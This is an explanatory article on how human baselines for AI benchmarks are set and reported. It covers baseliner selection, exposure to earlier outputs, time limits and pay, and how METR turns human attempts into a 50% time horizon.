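# Human Baselines for AI Tasks and the Effects of Seeing Earlier Outputs

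## What a human baseline is and where earlier outputs can influence it

A human baseline is measured or estimated human performance on a task, which researchers use as a reference for an AI system's performance on the same task. Without one, a test score is hard to interpret, because 60% on a set of biology questions could be well below or well above a trained biologist's score. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) noted that Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on chemical and biological tests only with those of other Gemini models. When they added published scores of human experts, they found that the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. They cautioned that on one test the experts had answered a harder version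 than the model had.

Comparisons are harder for AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. Their tasks often resemble paid work, which people do at very different speeds and to very different standards.

### "Human level" on a software bug

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI created in 2024, is a collection of 500 tasks that each involve fixing a bug in an open-source Python library. The agent receives the codebase and a user's description of the bug, but not the developers' eventual fix, and automated tests then check its code. OpenAI has since stopped using the collection in its own evaluations, for reasons it gave in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, but the records of how people worked on the tasks remain useful.

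Whether an agent fixes the bug at human level depends on which human it is compared with. A maintainer, who looks after the library and approves changes to it, may recognise the fault immediately, while a capable engineer new to the project may need hours of reading first. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, proposed a much broader reference group, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This suits their aim of placing AI systems within the whole range of human cognition. But most such adults cannot program, so an agent that fixed one bug in ten would probably outperform them.

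The tools people may use matter as much. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biological tasks that people solve partly by writing code, told baseliners (people whose attempts can serve as a human baseline) not to use AI, and asked those hired through a freelancing site to run screen-capture software as a check. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), where the task is to build an AI agent for a simulated business user, let baseliners use the coding assistant Claude Code. If baseliners could use Claude Code on the bug, the human result would be partly the assistant's work.

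A time limit can change the result just as sharply. For *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test of web research in Korean, four native speakers worked through 60 questions under a time limit. They got nine right and seven wrong, and left 44 unanswered. Their accuracy is 15% if unanswered questions count as failures and 56% if only submitted answers count. Neither figure measures how well they could have done with much more time per question.

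The baseline also depends on how bug fixes are judged. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches from SWE-bench Verified and 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. The human baseline is 100% by the automated tests but 68% by the maintainers' reviews. Even after METR rescaled the results so that 68% counted as full marks, the agents scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. That gap may not hold for current agents, since those in the study date from 2024 and 2025. The 68% figure doesn't depend on which agents were tested, but it comes from few patches and from reviewers who lacked their usual automated checks.

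### The forms a baseline takes

In a timed attempt, a human baseliner works on a task and the evaluator records how long it took. The human baselines for HCAST, a set of 189 software, machine-learning and security tasks, come from 563 such attempts, according to a comparison of benchmarks in *Buildrix* (2026). Evaluators use human times as a scale for measuring AI agents. The most prominent such measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to complete tasks that a statistical model predicts an agent has a 50% probability of completing.

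An evaluator can also fix the budget, such as hours, computing power or a number of moves, and record how good the result is. The 24 expert baseliners of *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of skill in experimental research, had the same computing and clock time as the AI systems, and the best human attempt on each task became the baseline. For the games in ARC-AGI-3, the organisers drew 486 participants from the general public and stopped play on each game after 30 minutes, according to *VISTA* (2026), a paper on AI reasoning in interactive environments. Their baseline for a level is the upper-median number of actions among first-time players who completed it. Both baselines are human scores on a fixed budget, but the *TasteVal* baseline represents the best of a few specialists, while the ARC-AGI-3 baseline represents a fairly ordinary player who completed the level.

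Sometimes the baseline is a reference deliverable, a piece of human work that already exists or that an expert produces once, and graders compare the AI's product with it. GDPval uses deliverables from experts in 44 occupations and reports a win rate, the share of comparisons in which graders prefer the AI's version. The adopted repairs in METR's study served the same purpose. Their weakness is that they were not produced under conditions set for the comparison. Human developers usually revise a repair after comments from reviewers, as METR noted, whereas the agents had one try.

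The baseline that takes the least work is an expert estimate, for which nobody does the task. OpenAI had software developers sort each SWE-bench task into one of four time bands, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reports that they put 196 of the 500 tasks in the final set into the shortest band and estimated that 45 would take more than an hour. The research group Epoch AI summarised this as experienced engineers being able to complete around 90% of the tasks in under an hour. Epoch AI explains that the figure comes from annotators' estimates, but people quoting it can easily leave that out, and it then sounds like a measurement.

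### Where a prior output can enter

A prior output is any work, answer or score on the same task that an AI or a human produced before the person began. Exposure means seeing a prior output. It can happen while a person does the task, estimates how long it takes, or grades the result.

A baseliner who has read an agent's patch, or the fix that the project adopted, no longer has to find the bug, so the recorded time is closer to the time needed for checking and typing. Evaluators guard against this mostly by restricting who can be a baseliner. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of short problems that people solve easily without tools, excluded anyone who had written or reviewed an item from being a baseliner for it. *AppSci-Bench* used baseliners who had no access to the benchmark's repository.

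An attempt is unaided if the baseliner had no AI tools or exposure to earlier outputs, and AI-assisted if AI tools or AI drafts were available. A coding assistant's suggestions are not strictly prior outputs, because it produces them during the work, but the baseliner still reads an AI's answer before settling on one. Some cases are mixed, as in *TasteVal*, where experts could use an AI model to write their code but not to design experiments or interpret the results, which was the skill being tested.

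Exposure at the estimating stage is less obvious, but it clearly occurred in the SWE-bench estimates. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* told annotators to open the adopted repair first and to study it again when they assessed the tests. Only then did they estimate how long an experienced engineer who had spent a few hours with the codebase would need to understand the problem and write a solution. A three-line repair looks quick to someone who has already seen it, even if finding those three lines took a day. The examples in the answer options may have strengthened that impression by partly tying the time bands to the size of the change, from adding some assertions (under 15 minutes) to changing over 100 lines (the longest band). But the repair also gave annotators real information about the work, and without it they might have misjudged the problem altogether. Every annotator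 received the same instructions, so there is no unexposed group from which to tell the size or even the direction of the effect.

A grader is a person who judges finished work; a model in that role is a model grader. Graders have to see the work itself, so the exposure that matters for them is to anything beyond it, such as an earlier score, another grader's opinion or a rival answer. METR's maintainers could not run the usual tests, and METR told them that the patches had already passed an automated grader. This was useful, but it also gave them an earlier verdict on the work they were about to judge. Reed and colleagues kept their initial verdicts separate when they rated companies' model reports. For most evaluations, two analysts worked separately and wrote down their reasons before all three authors met to settle disagreements. The Gemini report had only one initial analyst because time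 was short.

Seeing an earlier answer can improve a person's judgement, because the answer may be right. But it can also cause anchoring, where a judgement moves closer to a value or answer seen beforehand than the information it provides justifies. For example, shoppers tend to think a coat is worth more when it is marked down from £400 than when no old price is shown, even if the shop made that price up.

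Discussions of these problems often use the word "blind" for two separate things. A person can be blind to a prior output, which means they haven't seen it. A grader can also be blind to the source, which means they see the work without being told whether a human or an AI made it. This is called source-blind grading. The maintainers in METR's study graded source-blind, since nobody told them who had written a patch, although METR warned that they might have recognised some of the human repairs. But they were not blind to a prior output when the same review form asked how long they would need to write a proper patch from scratch, because they had a finished patch in front of them. A grader may also be in the opposite position, knowing that an AI wrote an essay but not having seen any other grader's mark for it.

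### What benchmark reports disclose

A reader can rarely check any of this from the published report. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the papers behind 101 benchmarks for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. A language model found the relevant passages, and one of the researchers verified every entry. Only 49 of the papers gave a human baseline, and 28 gave a human score without reporting how many people had produced it. One paper reported a time limit, and one reported the screen resolution.

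Kang and colleagues then tested how much such details matter. Their participants answered 960 questions from ten benchmarks. They saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and saw the question either before the image or only after it. In the main online study, human accuracy ranged from 66.9% in the hardest of the four conditions to 81.0% in the easiest, and on one benchmark the gap was 24 points. Of the 20 models tested, 13 beat the people who saw the image only briefly, and six beat those who knew the question beforehand and had unlimited time. Seven models were therefore above or below human level depending on viewing time and question order, which almost no report gives.

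The glimpse is an extreme case, since few benchmark designers would measure a human baseline by showing an image for less than a tenth of a second. When participants could look freely, seeing the question first raised scores by about five points, which is probably closer to the uncertainty in an ordinary report. Kang and colleagues also stress that missing documentation is not evidence that a study was careless. The original researchers may have controlled everything well, but readers can't check.

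McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies, then drew up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for the reports that AI companies publish about dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. To meet the minimum standard for a human baseline, a report must give the number of participants and their qualifications, summary statistics of their performance, the time they had and the resources they could use. Full credit also requires a description of recruitment, a measure of uncertainty, the incentives offered and the time people actually spent on a typical question. Evaluators should disclose any important difference between the human and AI tests, for instance if people answered only a random subset of the questions. A company that gives no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

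Before the standard appeared, reporting practices varied even among companies that published a lot. Reed and colleagues applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, each of which included a version of the same virology test. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the human scores for the test, but Google DeepMind did not.

STREAM also has an item on whether grading was blinded, and its example answer makes clear that this means graders did not know whether a person or a model wrote the response. Neither the checklist nor the *HumanVQA* audit has an item on exposure to earlier outputs. The question about resources would show whether baseliners had AI tools, but an evaluator could answer every item in full without mentioning that the person who estimated a task's length had already read its solution.

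## Who attempts the tasks and under what conditions

To set a human baseline, an evaluator must decide who will attempt the tasks, what they may know and use, and how much to pay them. Less capable people make the AI look better because they lower a baseline score or lengthen a baseline completion time. Longer human times give the agent a longer 50% time horizon.

### Choosing the people

Laypeople set the lowest bar on specialised work. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview, the METR researcher David Rein said that METR looked for people whose normal work might include the task, rather than timing people picked at random. He explained that people picked at random don't do these tasks in ordinary life, so their times would be little help in judging what work an agent could take over.

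The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that times taken only from capable people hide how rare the capability is. Someone who knows how to solve a simple differential equation may take no longer than most people take to multiply 67 by 34 by hand, but far fewer people can solve the equation at all. Rein replied that METR wanted to leave expertise out of the measure. Models could already answer science questions that very few people can, yet they struggled with ordinary jobs that have many steps, and he hoped that the time a competent person needs would better capture that weakness. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how long the work takes a competent person, even if most people could never finish it.

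Professionals also differ widely from one another. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon using baseliners from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The baseliners averaged about five years of relevant experience, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Kwa and colleagues thought they were probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would shorten the measured times. But one of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), noted that top engineers, such as those at AI labs, would be faster still.

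An evaluator can avoid some of the argument over which group should be the baseline by testing several. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with laypeople, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. The AI systems were more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts had chosen their issues, researched them in advance and practised for hours. Once a model beats some of the strongest people available, the choice among weaker groups matters much less.

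### Recruitment and screening

Screening people for ability raises the human baseline, while recruiting whoever is easy to reach can raise or lower it. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 competition on problems from a very difficult mathematics benchmark. About forty people competed in eight teams, and each had to show exceptional ability, for instance through a PhD or a strong competition record. But they came largely from the Boston area, which has few specialists in analysis, and no team had experts in all four advanced fields. Epoch AI concluded that the average team score was probably slightly lower than teams with experts in all four would achieve. The organisers had also chosen problems to suit the participants, which helped them.

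METR's recruitment has drawn much sharper criticism. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin pointed out that METR found its 140 baseliners for HCAST, its main set of longer tasks, primarily through its employees' professional networks. The time-horizon paper used 286 successful attempts on 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task, and the same person often supplied times for several tasks. Witkin called this an extremely small and clearly biased sample and said nobody could generalise from it to software engineers, let alone to "humans", the word METR uses when it publicises the results.

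METR did not comment before the essay appeared. Its January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons doesn't mention Witkin but discusses some of the same problems. The note's author conceded that each task had few baselines and that some had only estimated times, but argued that this matters little for the long-run trend because task lengths vary by a factor of roughly 10,000. Kwa and colleagues had tested this by multiplying every task's length by a random factor drawn from the spread of real baseline times, and the projected trend barely changed. Witkin is right, though, that the error bars on each model's horizon leave out uncertainty about the human times.

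That test addresses the sample's small size but not its bias, since random errors tend to cancel out and consistent ones don't. It isn't obvious which way METR's sample is biased. Contacts of METR's staff are probably better engineers than most, which would make the times too short. Witkin also notes that METR acknowledges baseliners sometimes received tasks outside their speciality, which would make the times too long. McCaslin and colleagues ask AI companies to disclose any feature of recruitment likely to bias a sample, and hiring through staff contacts is a clear example.

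### Familiarity with the project

Context has the largest measured effect in this area. Kwa and colleagues define it as information that experienced employees use but that is missing from the task description and unknown to most outside experts. People without context take longer, so baselines based on their times favour the AI.

Kwa and colleagues at METR took five recent issues from an internal METR code repository and split one in two because it described separate problems. They recorded how long the repository's maintainers took to resolve the issues, and asked outside contractors from their pool of baseliners to try the same work. Maintainers then graded the results as they would a colleague's code. A score of 1 meant they could accept the code as it stood, 0.75 that it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 that it needed minor changes first, and 0 that it was wrong and needed fundamental reworking.

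| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1.0 | about 16 times |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | about 5.5 times |
| 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min (on a slight variant) | 1.0 | about 14 times |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | about 18 times |

Issue 1 was an error message about a missing file in the code that draws METR's graphs. The maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes and the contractor in 81, and both fixes received full marks. Issue 8 was a statistical procedure that failed to reweight some of the data. The maintainer took 20 minutes and the contractor 113, but the contractor's version still needed changes, so the true slowdown was greater than the ratio of these times. The two remaining issues have no contractor times, so the slowdown range of 5 to 18 times is based on four comparisons.

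The ratios may also be misleading about how context affects completion time. On all four issues, the contractor needed between 64 and 93 minutes more than the maintainer, whether the job took the maintainer 5 minutes or 20. That looks more like a fixed amount of time spent learning how the repository works than a general slowness. If so, contractors might be only slightly slower than maintainers on a job lasting several days. But four issues are too few to tell, and a longer job may well require understanding more of the project.

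Kwa and colleagues then ran three AI models from 2024 on the issues and found that the models' success fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. The clearest case was issue 11, which involved writing simple comments in ten files. It took a maintainer five minutes, but the models essentially failed it in about thirty runs. Those models would often fail a task that takes a contractor an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues therefore suggested that time horizons may correspond better to the labour of someone with little context.

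The fit was loose, however. OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.875 on issue 1 and 0.85 on the second part of issue 9. Those scores are about what its 39-minute horizon would predict for five-minute tasks, and well above the prediction for tasks of more than an hour. The contractors and the models also struggled for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the repository's tools and techniques, while the models knew them but couldn't cope with the larger codebase. Their results may have been similar partly by chance.

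Witkin took the same table as near-proof that METR's human times are inflated and that the models' abilities are therefore overstated. A common defence is that an error affecting all tasks by the same factor would leave the rate of progress unchanged. METR found that the horizon doubled about every seven months, so even if all the human times were ten times too long, any given milestone would arrive only about two years later. Witkin answered that the error is unlikely to be the same for all tasks. A specialist might finish long tasks much faster but couldn't save much time on very short ones, in which case progress would be slower than the graph shows.

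METR's four issues do not support this, since the slowdown was proportionally largest on the five-minute jobs. But they don't include any long jobs with a contractor's time, and METR's data are weakest on long jobs. Most of its longer tasks have no human baseline, and the METR note cites a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that a systematic error in the estimated lengths of these tasks could distort how much progress seemed to accelerate in 2025. Some readers of Witkin's essay pointed to similar trends in other fields. Witkin replied in Transformer, which had published the essay, that many of those trends also rely on annotators' guesses about how long tasks take.

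### Instructions and tools

People take longer on a task when they first have to make sense of unfamiliar instructions, especially if the task is short. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they had once known, such as how to set up port forwarding.

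For tasks that take only seconds, this overhead would make up most of the measured time. METR therefore had its own employees do them in a purpose-built web application, which started timing after the general instructions and stopped when they chose an answer.

The goal baseliners are given also affects their results. METR gave HCAST baseliners a target score and rewarded speed. For another set of tasks, RE-Bench, it told baseliners to get the best score they could in a fixed time. People with a target score stop once their result is acceptable, while people told to get the best score keep improving it, so they produce better work and set a baseline that is harder to beat.

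Better tools also make the baseline harder to beat. METR's baseliners on HCAST worked in the same computing environment as the agents, while METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. Using the same environment controls for differences in setup, but it may slow down professionals who are used to a different one. FrontierMath's competitors could search the internet and write code on their own laptops, but they could not use generative AI. RE-Bench's baseliners could use AI tools, and Kwa and colleagues warned that this may have raised the human scores.

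### Time limits and repeated attempts

*RE-Bench* shows most clearly how much the outcome can depend on the time limit. Wijk, Lin and colleagues published it in 2024 to test whether AI agents could do the work of researchers who develop AI. Its seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning engineering include making a training program run faster and repairing a model with scrambled internal data. The person or agent receives a working but poor solution, a computer with one to six powerful graphics processors, and a way to check the score while working.

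Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each, with instructions to score as highly as possible. In 82% of the attempts they improved on the starting solution enough to get a score above zero, and in 24% they equalled or beat a strong solution that the designers had prepared. The best agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, which were leading models at the time. The comparison came out differently at each time budget:

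| Total time for each side | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the human experts |
| 8 hours | The humans narrowly beat the best agents |
| 32 hours, over several attempts | The humans scored twice as high as the best agent |

The agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as often as people did. Most of these achieved almost nothing, but a few were excellent, and on one task both models wrote a faster program than any of the nine experts who tried it. People started slowly but kept improving, so stopping everyone after two hours would have shown a large AI lead.

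The human advantage at eight hours has since disappeared. METR now counts a run on these tasks as a success if it reaches a threshold based on human performance. In Kwa and colleagues' paper, that threshold was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which compiles METR's published run logs, lists success rates of about 1% for o1-preview, 19% for o3, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates cannot show how far a model exceeds the average expert, or whether the best experts would still win with more time.

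A hiring test at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, suggests that time limits still affected comparisons between people and AI for models newer than those of 2024. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes a programming exercise in which applicants speed up code for a simulated chip and may use AI to help. More than 1,000 people have taken it. Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, matched the best human result within the two-hour limit, but the best human result with unlimited time was still well ahead. Hume observed that people typically spend half of the two hours understanding the problem. A short limit therefore takes away a much larger share of a person's useful working time than of a model's. Later models may have overtaken the best human solution, as they did on RE-Bench.

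For the 32-hour comparison in RE-Bench, Wijk and colleagues took the best result from several experts who worked independently and whose hours added up to 32. They did the same with repeated agent runs. Extra attempts raise a baseline even if nobody works longer, because one lucky or well-suited attempt can set the result.

In the FrontierMath competition, the average team solved 19% of the 23 problems in four and a half hours. The human score rises to 35% if a problem counts as solved when any of the eight teams solved it. The AI model o4-mini scored 22% with one attempt at each problem, so whether it beat the human baseline depends on which of the two scores Epoch AI used. The higher score partly makes up for specialists missing from individual teams, since some team usually had the right one. But it also gives humans up to eight attempts at each problem to the model's one, and it assumes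 that someone can tell which team is right.

Epoch AI judged that a fair human score for the competition was between 20% and 30%. Adjusting for the easier mix of problems in the full benchmark raised the two human scores to about 30% and 52%. These adjusted scores are not very reliable, because the same adjustment would have predicted about 37% for o4-mini, which scored 19% on the full benchmark. Whether humans or AI rank higher is now mostly a historical question. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath.

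### Pay

Rewards for good results should raise human scores and shorten times. Hackenburg and colleagues offered their expert persuaders bonuses of £1,000, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain their defeat. Epoch AI paid its winning team $1,000 and gave participants without a prize $150.

METR's payment scheme is harder to judge. According to Witkin, HCAST baseliners earned $50 to $100 an hour plus two possible bonuses. Anyone who succeeded at a task received a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time all baseliners spent on it. The bonus for the fastest was their full hourly rate multiplied by that average time. Witkin objected that people paid by the hour earn more by working slowly, and that most could not count on the speed bonus.

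If a baseliner earns $80 an hour on a task that takes four hours on average, an extra hour of work pays $80, while being fastest earns a $320 bonus. With around three attempts per task, each person has a realistic chance at the bonus, so the hourly rate may not have slowed people down overall. Witkin also doesn't give times from people who did the same tasks for a fixed fee. The bonuses also encouraged people to give up early on tasks they might fail, which matters when evaluators combine attempts into a single number.

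### Twelve accountants and a perfect score

*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, October 2026) reports a test by the company Mercor in which 12 accountants worked without AI on four month-end tasks. They had to find the right figures in a company's files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results. They scored about 37% on average, with results ranging from zero to about 90%, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and took less than ten minutes for each.

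The sample is large enough to show that the model did better than these accountants on these tasks, but it provides much weaker evidence about accountants in general. If the participants' average scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, a 95% confidence interval for the average accountant would run from roughly 21% to 53%, even if Mercor had drawn the 12 at random from the profession. The model's perfect score is also limited evidence of its reliability. A model that gets full marks on 90% of attempts would still score 20 out of 20 about one time in eight, and repeating the same four tasks provides little evidence of how the model would do on others.

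Barton calls the participants junior, although they were all licensed and averaged about five and a half years of experience. The task writers had expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%. They expected low scores because Mercor had originally designed the tasks to make AI models fail, with easily missed details that affect later figures, so overlooking one number could ruin the result.

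Mercor simplified the tasks from its accounting benchmark for the study. According to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, even the best models rarely get one of the full versions entirely right in a single attempt, although they satisfy most of the criteria. The perfect score therefore applies only to the simplified tasks. Barton similarly points out that the score does not cover the whole job, since the study did not test skills such as talking to clients or asking the right questions.

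Mercor also has a commercial interest in the subject. It supplies human experts to train AI models, and Fortune (2026) reported that it had hired 30,000 contractors in the previous year. It isn't clear which result would benefit it most. If AI outperforms accountants by a wide margin, that draws attention to Mercor's benchmarks, but it could also make human accountants seem less necessary as trainers. An independent replication with more people would be more useful than speculation about Mercor's motives.

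### The dispute over equal conditions

Most of these evaluators tried to give people and AI the same instructions, tools and time. Wijk and colleagues argued for this because agents that do much worse than experts with the same resources probably can't replace them. If conditions differ, the gap might come from a better computer or clearer instructions.

An agent that matches the experts under equal conditions may still be unable to replace them, because those conditions leave out much of the experts' work. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that their tasks were smaller than real research, with clearer goals and quicker feedback.

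Testing people and AI models under the same conditions can also remove advantages that only the people would normally have. The accountants in Mercor's study had no colleagues to ask and knew nothing about the company beyond its files, which Barton says made the tasks harder. METR's contractors had never seen the repository. In ordinary work, people build up this knowledge over months and get comments on their drafts, whereas a model usually starts without it.

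Witkin concludes that a model's success should be compared with the time taken by someone with the relevant expertise, because employers mostly give people tasks they expect them to complete. That standard suits a manager who can hand a bug to a maintainer and have it fixed in five minutes. But if the only maintainer has left, the realistic alternative is a newcomer who needs 81 minutes. Both times are correct, so if a report gives only one of them as the "human" time, readers have to guess which situation it describes.

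Evaluators can also equalise conditions by restricting the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues let their experts practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at key moments. The experts still matched the AI only after the researchers limited it to human speed and human-length messages. This result helps explain the AI's advantage, which came largely from supplying more information quickly, but it doesn't predict what happens outside the laboratory, where nobody has to slow the AI down. In a separate test without those limits, the AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real charity donations.

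METR puts people into an agent's test environment, whereas staff at Epoch AI gave models tasks from their own jobs, such as graphic design and planning research. The models had to gather context for themselves. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% when judged by the standards that Epoch AI applies to human work. A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for an employee. These tests restore the context that is lost when people and models work under equal conditions, but they compare models with what an employer expects. Nobody timed or scored an employee doing the same tasks, so some of the staff might have fallen short too.

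## Turning human attempts into a reference number

People's times and scores on the same task vary, so an evaluator has to reduce them to one value for each task. METR combines the values for many tasks into a single number for each AI model, the 50% time horizon. METR has published most of the choices behind this number, and other people have tested the effects of changing them.

### From attempts to a task length

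The original study by Kwa and colleagues used just over 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Of these attempts, 558 were on the longer tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench and averaged about four and a half hours. The other 249 were on tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password.

People succeeded in 236 of the 249 attempts at short tasks but in only 286 of the 558 attempts at longer ones. An appendix lists the same 286 successes but only about 460 attempts on the HCAST tasks. The success rate on longer tasks was therefore 51% or 62%, depending on which attempts are counted.

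METR first discarded invalid attempts, such as those in which someone used a forbidden AI tool. It then discarded the failures and took the geometric mean of the remaining times for each task. The geometric mean of three times is the cube root of their product. Successes at 30, 60 and 240 minutes have a geometric mean of about 76 minutes, while their ordinary average is 110.

The geometric mean suits these data because people's times differ by ratios more than by fixed numbers of minutes. If a task typically takes an hour, roughly as many people need two hours as need half an hour. One very slow person also has less influence on a geometric mean than on an ordinary average. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicted the AI models' performance better. They estimated the lengths of 21 HCAST tasks for which they had no human baseline.

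### Setting the pass mark

METR also reduces each AI attempt to a pass or a fail. Many tasks have only two possible scores, so this is automatic. For HCAST tasks with a range of scores, METR set a target for the human baseliners by hand and later applied it to the models, so an HCAST success means the same thing for a person and an AI.

RE-Bench set no target, so METR rates every task at eight hours and uses the average score of the seven-to-nine-hour attempts as the pass mark. This is fairly demanding, since about half of the people who made those attempts would fail if their scores were spread evenly around the average. An eight-hour rating on HCAST, by contrast, comes only from people who reached the target.

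Pass marks also discard information, since a near miss counts the same as no progress. Kwa and colleagues tried using the full range of scores instead, which gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of nearly two hours. They thought this was too long, because averaging half marks on a task is usually easier than matching a human half the time.

### The formula

Each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits this equation to the results:

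p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted probability that the model succeeds at a task, t is the task's length in human time, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The logarithms are natural, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The values of t come from the human data, and the fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that make the model's actual passes and fails most likely. To keep groups of similar tasks from dominating the result, METR gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n.

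Suppose a model has a horizon h of 120 minutes and a slope of 1, and the task takes people 240 minutes. Then log 120 − log 240 is −log 2, or about −0.69, and e⁰·⁶⁹ is about 2. The predicted success rate is 1/(1 + 2), or one in three. On a 120-minute task, the difference between the logarithms is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%, which is why h is called the 50% time horizon. On a 60-minute task, the predicted success rate is two in three.

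The same equation gives a horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or 30 minutes in this example. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, so a model with a two-hour 50% horizon reached 80% success only on tasks of around half an hour or less.

In this equation, the choice of baseliners also sets the scale of the horizon. If METR had hired slower people who took c times as long on every task, a horizon of ch would predict the same success rates with the new times as h did with the old ones, because log(ch) − log(ct) equals log h − log t. The best-fitting slope would stay the same and the horizon would be c times as long, even though the model's results would be unchanged. For example, if everyone had taken twice as long, a two-hour horizon would have become a four-hour one.

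The baseliners had little context, so METR advises readers of its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

A model with a 50% success rate at a given task length may always succeed on some tasks of that length and always fail on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. According to the same METR page, it always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length must explain most of that difference.

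In one experiment, a change that made a task take humans longer made it easier for an AI model. Kwa and colleagues took a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of files, replaced the informative file names with meaningless ones, and made the question vaguer. The human time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original question had contained the phrase "AR report". The model often searched for that phrase, found nothing because the report was called the "ARA report", and guessed. The vaguer question led it to search more widely. This was only one task, but it shows why t shouldn't be treated as a pure measure of difficulty.

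The equation also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by re-estimating the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. This may be partly because METR's baseliners spent much of their time on short tasks reading instructions, which lengthens a task without making it harder for a model.

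### What happens to the failures

Discarding failed attempts makes tasks look shorter. Suppose that five people try a task. Three succeed after 30, 60 and 240 minutes, and two fail after 300 and 480. The task's length depends heavily on how the evaluator combines these attempts:

| Method | Task length |
|---|---|
| Fastest success | 30 minutes |
| Geometric mean of the successes | 76 minutes |
| Median, treating the failures as unfinished | 240 minutes |
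| Total time of all five people, per success | 370 minutes |

To calculate the median, the evaluator assumes that the two people who failed would have needed more than 300 and 480 minutes, respectively. The median of the five times is then 240 minutes, no matter how long those two would have taken. Some of the difference from METR's method comes from using a median, but including the two failures raises that median from 60 minutes to 240.

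Treating failures as unfinished attempts works well if people stopped for reasons unrelated to their chances of finishing, such as an appointment, but less well if they stopped because they had no idea how to continue, since some of them might never have finished.

The last row is the total human time an employer would expect to pay for if they tried one person after another until somebody succeeded. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used this approach for several other benchmarks. On OSWorld, a test of operating a computer through its screen, people succeeded 72.36% of the time, so METR divided every task's time by 0.7236, which made it 38% longer. METR did not make this correction to its own tasks, and acknowledged that this might make their horizons look too short compared with the others.

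METR gives two reasons for ignoring failures. Showing how the chance of success on a task rises with time would take far more than a handful of attempts, and many baseliners seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to models. Some lacked the right expertise, and others gave up for no clear reason, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted.

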